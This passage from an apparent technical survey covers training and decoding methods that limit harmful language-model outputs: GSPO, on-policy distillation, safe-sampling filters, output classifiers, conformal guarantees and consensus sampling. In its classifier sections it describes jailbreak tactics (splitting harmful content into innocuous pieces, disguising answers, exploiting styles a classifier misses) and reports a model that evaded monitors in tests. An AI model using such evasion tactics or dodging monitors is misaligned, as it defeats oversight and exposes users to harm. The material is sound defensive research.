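where $\Delta$ measures how bad the translation $y$ is compared with the reference $y^*$. In their example, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected loss of −0.50. Moving most of the probability to the best candidate, for 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, lowers it to −0.83. If the loss is the harm function, the expected loss is exactly the risk $q(x)$.

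Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so Shen and colleagues used about 100 samples per sentence. That works for translation quality, which varies from one sample to the next, but a harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only 9.5% of sets of 100 samples.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) used REINFORCE with translation and summary scores as rewards. With 10,000 words and 20 positions, there are $10^{80}$ possible sentences, so a model starting from random parameters would almost never find a good one. The method therefore starts from a model trained with the usual per-token loss and gradually lets it use its own predictions. On all three tasks, this gave better greedy outputs than the alternatives.

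Modern reinforcement learning for language models saves time by sampling a large batch of answers and making several updates with them, so most updates use answers from a slightly older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt and gives every token in the answer the same credit. To correct for the older model, it multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

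Zheng and colleagues argue that these token-level ratios mostly add noise, because importance sampling needs an average over many samples and each position has only one sampled token. They propose the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio for the complete answer:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

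The exponent normalises for length. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the plain ratio is about 21,000, but $s(y)$ is 1.01. GSPO stops reinforcing an answer once $s(y)$ exceeds 1.0004, which for 1,000 tokens means the answer has become about 1.5 times as probable as before. GRPO applies its limit, which is 1.27 in these experiments, to each token separately.

On mathematics and programming, GSPO learned faster than GRPO with the same amount of computation, although it excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates. It was also more stable for models that use only some of their subnetworks for each token. In one such model, about 10% of the active subnetworks changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate.

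The theoretical argument is less clear than the results. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the plain sequence ratio corrects exactly for sampling from the older model but has high variance, while the token ratio has low variance but is biased. GSPO takes a root of the sequence ratio, which makes its ratio biased too. The paper proposes multiplying the token ratios only up to the current position.

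GSPO and GRPO both use a single reward per answer, so comparing them shows how to train stably on such a reward but does not show whether finer scores would be better. Zheng and colleagues also describe a version of GSPO that allows different credit for each token.

### Token-level signals on the model's own text

On-policy distillation combines detailed feedback with the prefixes that a model meets in use. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates its own next-token probabilities after every prefix in that answer. As in DAgger, an expert gives advice in situations the learner reached. The usual objective is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. If $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the student's probability for token $t$ divided by the teacher's, the exact gradient is

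$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s\Big].$$

The full gradient attributes to each token all the later disagreement it leads to. In practice, most developers keep only the token's own term, $g_t\,\ell_t$. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut is biased but much less noisy. For an output of $T$ tokens, the full sum has on the order of $T^2$ products, so its variance can grow with $T^4$, while the shortcut's variance grows at most with $T^2$. If answers become ten times as long, the variance can increase by a factor of up to 10,000 for the full gradient and up to 100 for the shortcut.

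The shortcut's bias might even be useful for safety. Suppose the student and a safe teacher both open with "Sure" equally often, but only the student follows it with burglary instructions. The full gradient makes "Sure" less probable, so training samples the harmful continuation less and less often. The shortcut corrects the continuation without changing the probability of "Sure".

The strongest results concern reasoning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, compressed models to less than three bits per parameter and first trained them to match a teacher on stored text. After this stage, 70% of one model's answers on a mathematics benchmark ended in repetitive loops. On-policy distillation reduced this to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the uncompressed model's 27.2%. More training on stored text helped much less. The on-policy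 stage also rewarded correct final answers, so the teacher's token-level feedback doesn't account for all of the improvement.

The method's main weakness also appears in loops. Fu, Huang and colleagues found that when a student fell into a loop, the teacher gave high probabilities to the repeated tokens too, so every token scored well even though the text was useless, much like the answer about the key and the alarm code. Their remedy compares the two models on the teacher's most probable tokens instead of only the sampled one. It raised average accuracy in mathematics from 36.4% to 41.7%. But just ignoring special tokens that the two models write differently raised it to 40.7%, so most of the improvement did not require the new objective.

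The teacher's feedback also gets worse as the student's text gets longer. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that training a student on only the first 30% of each answer's tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on only the last 30% taught it almost nothing. When the teacher continued a long prefix written by the student, the teacher's accuracy fell nearly to the student's level. The paper therefore gives later tokens less weight as disagreement between the two models accumulates. On a competition benchmark, this added 6.9 percentage points after ten training steps and 1.7 points at the end of training.

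Lowering the weights on later tokens could make safety worse, because shallow alignment already leaves those tokens mostly unchanged and lower weights would change them even less. The teacher may also be shallowly aligned. If so, a copy of the model with a safety instruction, as in the self-distillation experiment by Fu, Yu and colleagues, would teach the student to refuse at the start but then largely agree with a harmful continuation.

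Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's difficulty with flawed prefixes "reversed exposure bias". Their method returns to the last good step and lets the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction, so it resembles the examples in recovery training. The method improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

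Students may also fail to learn things they never write. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a student that followed a multi-step format perfectly but looked up wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. Training the student on the teacher's own texts, with the KL divergence in the other direction, taught it the right numbers. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) found, across models and tasks, that training can stall while much of the disagreement with the teacher remains. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that students can lose properties that ordinary task scores do not measure, and safety could be one of them.

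Distillation can also reduce exposure bias without using the student's own prefixes. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students on stored text with a mixture of the teacher's full distribution and a single token sampled from it. The single token helps where one wrong choice ruins the rest, such as a plus sign in a calculation, and the full distribution helps where many words would do. The mixture beat on-policy methods on reasoning and programming with about a tenth of the training resources.

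### Whose prefixes to train on

The choice of how finely to score an answer is separate from the choice of whose prefixes to train on. All four combinations exist.

| | Prefixes from stored text | Prefixes from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate term for each token | Supervised fine-tuning, recovery training | On-policy distillation |
| Score for the complete answer | DPO | RLHF, minimum risk training, GSPO |

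There is little direct evidence on how to score outputs for safety. It includes the DPO experiment with token-level harm scores and methods that reward complete answers, but no broad comparison of the two approaches. The findings about exploited step rewards, GSPO, position bias and reversed exposure bias come from reasoning, programming or similar tasks. They show what can go wrong in training, but not how often it would happen with a safety reward.

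Scoring each token does not make up for prefixes that are missing from the training samples. If a harmful opening has a probability of one in a thousand and on-policy training samples 64 answers to the request, the opening has a 6% chance of appearing at all. Once training has reduced its probability to one in a million, that chance is 0.006%. If the opening does not appear, the reward has no continuation of it to score, whether it scores tokens or whole outputs.

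A developer can supply the harmful opening and let the model write the rest. In the burglary example after safety training, this would make the gradient for the continuation a thousand times larger. But if the model almost never refuses after such an opening, its own continuations give training almost no refusals to reinforce. The next table treats refusing after the opening as a single choice and shows how strongly three objectives push up its log-odds when the teacher refuses 99.9% of the time.

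| Objective after a supplied harmful opening | Model refuses 0.1% of the time | Model refuses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss on stored refusals | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| On-policy distillation from the safe teacher | 0.014 | 1.73 |
| Harm score for the complete answer | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The scales of the three objectives are arbitrary, so the comparison within each row matters most. Training on stored refusals works best when the model hardly ever refuses, while both on-policy objectives become over a hundred times stronger once it refuses half the time. Where harm is already settled, the whole-answer score has no gradient, as Young's theorem implies. The calculation supports starting with recovery training, then training on-policy from supplied harmful openings.

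## Can checks during generation bound what a whole output contains?

Training can make harmful texts rare, but it leaves them all possible. A provider can also check the text while the model writes it, or before the user sees it. These checks can rule out whole outputs, but only if they recognise harm correctly.

### Sampling only safe outputs

The ideal is the model's own distribution with the harmful outputs removed and the rest rescaled:

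$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(1-h(x,y)\big)}{1-q(x)}.$$

*AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on generating valid code, states the defining property of this kind of distribution, which is that the probabilities of any two permitted outputs keep their original ratio. Among all distributions that give harmful outputs zero probability, this one also has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, $-\log(1-q(x))$.

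Sampling from it is simple if a program can compute $h$. The model writes a complete answer, and if the answer is harmful, the program discards it and the model writes another. In the burglary example before safety training, where the risk is 54%, this takes 2.2 answers on average. But the user sees nothing until an answer is complete, and a model that almost always complies would need many attempts.

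To get the same distribution one token at a time, let $V(s) = 1-q(x,s)$ be the probability that an answer starting with the prefix $s$ ends up harmless when the original model writes the rest. The probability of writing token $a$ next and then ending safely is $\pi(a \mid x,s)\,V(sa)$. Dividing by the total probability of ending safely from $s$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x, s) = \pi(a \mid x, s)\,\frac{V(sa)}{V(s)}.$$

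Constrained decoding usually takes a cruder approach, banning each token after which no permitted output is possible and rescaling the probabilities of the others. For formal grammars, such as the rules of a programming language, a program can compute from the prefix which tokens to ban. As *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, this method ignores how probable the valid continuations are. The burglary example shows the effect.

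| Output | Original model | Banning tokens one by one | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, then instructions | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful opening, then refusal | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| Refusal from the start | 40% | 40% | 87% |

The ban doesn't block the harmful opening because a refusal can still follow it. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a grammar allows all 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1 but only one that starts with 0. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, banning tokens gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

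Both methods prevent all harm if the check is perfect. Suppose instead that it misses a tenth of the burglary instructions, measured by their probability. Discarding complete answers then leaves an 11% chance (0.054/0.514) that the output contains burglary instructions. Banning tokens leaves a 28% chance (0.6 × 0.09/0.19), because the model still writes the harmful opening 60% of the time.

### Estimating whether a prefix can end safely

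Computing $V$ exactly would mean summing over all possible continuations. For grammars, grammar-aligned decoding methods learn from earlier samples how much probability leads to dead ends and correct later samples for it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) notes that these methods match the ideal only asymptotically. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes using a simpler statistical model to estimate the chance that the rest of the text will satisfy the constraint. No grammar defines harm, so for safety a developer has to learn $V$ from judged examples.

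*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a scorer for prefixes in two ways. In one, the model writes complete answers, and each prefix is labeled with its answer's final score. In the other, the scorer is trained to match a prefix's score to the average score one token later. During generation, the sampler multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the score of the prefix ending in that token, and rescales. This factor differs from the ideal one and never reaches zero. If the scores are exact, the burglary risk falls from 54% to 11% at $\lambda = 2$ and to below one in ten million at $\lambda = 10$. But a large $\lambda$ also magnifies scoring errors. At $\lambda = 10$, overestimating $V$ by 0.1 makes a token's weight 2.7 times too large.

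Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replace this factor with a threshold and allow only tokens after which $V$ is at least $c$. They prove that if the values are exact and some token always passes, the chance of a safe ending is at least $c$ after every prefix the filtered model can write. With $c = 0.999$, this guarantee comes close to the every-prefix promise, but it does not cover prefixes that someone else supplies.

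A strict threshold also interferes with answers that would have been safe. If a fraction $p$ of the original model's answers to a prompt are safe, the share of these safe answers in which $V$ ever falls below $c$ is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This is because, among safe answers, the odds of harm, $(1-V)/V$, do not increase on average from one token to the next, so they rarely rise far above their starting value. With $p = 0.99$, the limit is 1% for $c = 0.5$ and 9% for $c = 0.9$. For $c = 0.999$, the formula gives more than 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

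In practice, Einbinder and colleagues estimate $V$ with a small network that takes the model's internal state as input. If none of the sampled candidates passes the threshold, the program takes the best one anyway, so the minimum is no longer guaranteed. The researchers set $c$ using held-out safe answers so that the filter alters at most a chosen share of them. The table shows one comparison on three datasets.

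| Dataset | Harmless answers, original | Controlled decoding | Threshold | Safe answers the filter may alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

Controlled decoding ran at the lowest strength tested, so the comparison favours the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers in both training and testing, which probably makes every method in the table look better than it is. Even so, 6.5% of answers were harmful in the best case, 65 times a tolerance of one in a thousand. All the decoding methods used similar amounts of computation.

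*TreeCoder* (2025) lists sequential Monte Carlo among the core search methods for constrained generation. Like the method that Liu and colleagues use to estimate rare risks, it copies some unfinished answers and drops others. Here it favours answers that are likely to end safely, weighting each by the change in its estimated $V$. In the burglary example, about 60 of 100 unfinished answers start with the harmful opening, where $V$ is 0.1, and 40 start with a refusal, where $V$ is 1. The total weights are 6 and 40, so after copying, about 13 of the 100 have the harmful opening, as in the ideal distribution. Running more answers in parallel makes the method more accurate but takes more computation.

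### Mixing in a safer model

A developer can avoid estimating $V$ by using the predictions of a model that already refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning for medicine or finance often weakens a model's safety training, and Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) try to restore it without retraining. Their method, AlignBeam, usually takes the first six tokens of an answer from an equal mixture of the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of a small safety-trained model. It starts three candidate answers this way, uses the fine-tuned model to finish them, and returns the one that a judge model rates safest.

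Mixing alone gives little protection under sampling, because an equal mixture can at most halve a token's probability. If the specialist gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.6 and the safer model gives it 0.001, the mixture still gives it about 0.3. AlignBeam therefore relies on the judge and on choosing the most probable tokens in the mixture.

Across five models, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. The next table compares methods on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. LlamaGuard is a separate safety classifier that was applied here to finished answers.

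| Method | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixed opening for every answer | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% |
| LlamaGuard | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.6% |

The fixed opening did slightly better than AlignBeam on the harmful requests, with almost the same rate of mistaken refusals. On another set of harmless requests, AlignBeam raised refusals from 5.6% to 40.0%. Generation took about five times as much computation as usual, or twice as much with a single candidate and no judge. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

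AlignBeam raised the five models' average refusal rate on the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak by only 1.5 percentage points, to 21.0%. When AlignBeam mixed six tokens, one mathematics model began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixture to 20 tokens. The refusal rates above come from searching for refusal phrases, which would count such an answer as a refusal. However, the benchmarks' own judges rated even more of AlignBeam's answers as safe than the search counted as refusals.

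### Classifiers that read the output

A classifier that reads complete answers can judge the whole text, but the user has to wait until the answer is finished and checked. A streaming classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, but every check is another chance for a false alarm. With 50 independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per check, a streaming classifier would interrupt about 2.5% of harmless answers.

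Suppose that one output in a thousand is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens to a million outputs.

| | Total | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

About one in 100,000 passed outputs is harmful, a hundredfold reduction. But only 9% of the blocked outputs are harmful. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% raises that share to about two thirds but barely changes the risk in passed outputs, which depends mainly on how common harmful outputs are and what fraction of them the classifier misses. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) used real traffic in which 0.88% of conversations involved harassment. If harmful outputs were that common, about one in 11,000 outputs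 passed by the same classifier would be harmful.

These figures are averages over all users. If someone keeps repeating a request that always produces harmful instructions, about one attempt in a hundred gets past the checks.

An adversary can do better still, because 99% is an average over a particular test set of harmful outputs. Suppose the classifier catches every harmful output in that set except the 1% written in one unusual style. An adversary who discovers this can ask for that style every time, and the detection rate drops to zero.

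Detection rates can also change without an attacker. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that classifiers reading a model's internal activations had trouble with long inputs when trained on short ones. They designed new classifiers to handle long inputs.

### What laboratories have deployed

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more compute and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. Attackers could still split harmful information into harmless-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. A classifier that reads only the answer can easily miss either tactic, just as one that scores each word separately misses the danger of revealing both a key and an alarm code.

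The newer system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore reads the request and the answer together, which cut successful attacks by more than half. To save computation, a small classifier first screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. It uses the model's internal activations, much like the classifier in *Any-Depth Alignment*. The system adds about 1% to the computation, and in a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

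Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the new system and found one serious vulnerability. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not comparable to the miss rates in the table above, because the attempts weren't a random sample of harmful outputs and an attacker can reuse a method that works.

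Events in June 2026 showed how the classifier and the attacks change in response to each other. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic says the workaround gave access only to routine defensive security work. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model.

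Anthropic also chose over-refusal deliberately. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. By August, a retrained classifier had reduced these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin on cybersecurity, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

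OpenAI uses classifiers on internal activations in two of its GPT-5.6 models that can stop an unsafe answer during generation. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it also began monitoring every use of the model that involves tools for signs of misalignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute required as significant. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to do so in tests. Attempts to evade a monitor can therefore come from the model as well as the user.

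### Guarantees from calibration data

Some methods come with a proof about the outputs that pass. Conformal risk control chooses how strict a filter should be from $n$ judged examples. Let the loss be 1 if a harmful output passes and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss at strictness $\lambda$. The method picks the least strict setting $\hat\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\hat\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

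The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next example is at most $\alpha$, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies it to language models. For an $\alpha$ of one in a thousand, 999 examples are enough if no harmful output passes, and 9,999 are enough if at most nine do.

The proof requires that a stricter filter never increases the loss and that the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that their order carries no information. An attacker who writes unusual prompts violates the second condition. The guarantee is also an average over prompts and possible calibration sets, so it does not apply to each prompt individually. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each individual case are generally impossible with finite data.

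The guarantee holds even if the score used to decide what to block is inaccurate, because the method then blocks more. But the harm labels in the calibration data must be correct. If the judge that supplies those labels never labels coded instructions as harmful, the guarantee does not cover them.

This loss also counts a blocked output as a success. If the filter blocks 90% of outputs, and 0.1% of all outputs are harmful but pass, then 1% of the outputs users see are harmful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead bounds the error rate among the outputs that pass, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data. The number of examples needed depends greatly on the proof. With $\delta = 0.05$, a tolerated error rate of 0.1% and no observed failures, the simplest of Kotte's bounds needs about 1.8 million passed examples, and one that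 uses the variance needs about 8,600. The zero-failure bound for a filter fixed in advance needs about 3,000.

Kotte tested these guarantees on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, not on harm. When the calibration data came from a different dataset than the test data, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

Conformal methods can change what the model writes as well as filter its outputs. Earlier methods often delete doubtful claims from a finished answer, which can leave it incoherent. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples from the model's distribution restricted to a region of high confidence. This is the ideal described at the start of the section, with a calibrated score replacing the harm function.

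### "Almost surely safe" decoding

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a stronger result than a limit on the average. Each token has a safety cost of at least zero, and the complete answer has a budget $d$. The program tracks how much of the budget remains and makes the task cost infinite once it is used up. Their theorem states that if an optimal policy exists and has a finite expected cost, its answers satisfy

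$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{safe}}(x, y_{\le t}) \le d$$

with probability 1, where $C_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety cost and $\gamma$ a discount factor. The central step is short: any positive chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

The theorem assumes that a policy that never exceeds the budget exists, and it applies only to the exact optimum. The practical version, InferenceGuard, replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches among sampled continuations, with or without a learned estimate of future costs. It kept 91.04% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Even if the 100% result covered all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of about 0.09%.

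"Safe" here means that the cost model from *Safe RLHF* assigns a total cost below 10. InferenceGuard uses the same model to steer generation, so the test can't detect harm that the cost model misses. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee extends to jailbreaks.

### A guarantee without a harm classifier

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to recognise harm by comparing several models. Suppose at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe, but nobody knows which. The program draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and looks up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to it. It accepts the answer with probability

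$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

and otherwise tries again. After $R$ failed rounds, it gives no answer.

For any prompt and any definition of harm, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This is because the probability that one round outputs a given text is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities the models assign to it. That is never more than the average over the $s$ safest models, and $R$ rounds multiply the risk by at most $R$. If two of three models have a risk of one in a million on the burglary request and the third always gives instructions, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000.

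The proof requires exact output probabilities from every model, and enough of the models must be safe on the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a hidden backdoor in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. The bound covers only a single call, so repeated requests add to the risk.

Long answers pose a more basic difficulty, because safe models may word them differently. Suppose the two safe models share 98% of their probability at each token, and each puts the remaining 2% on tokens the other never writes. If the third model always gives instructions, ten rounds fail to produce an answer 1.7% of the time for 20-token answers and 99.98% of the time for 500-token answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always returns an answer after a limited number of rejections and excludes models it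 identifies as unsafe for the task.
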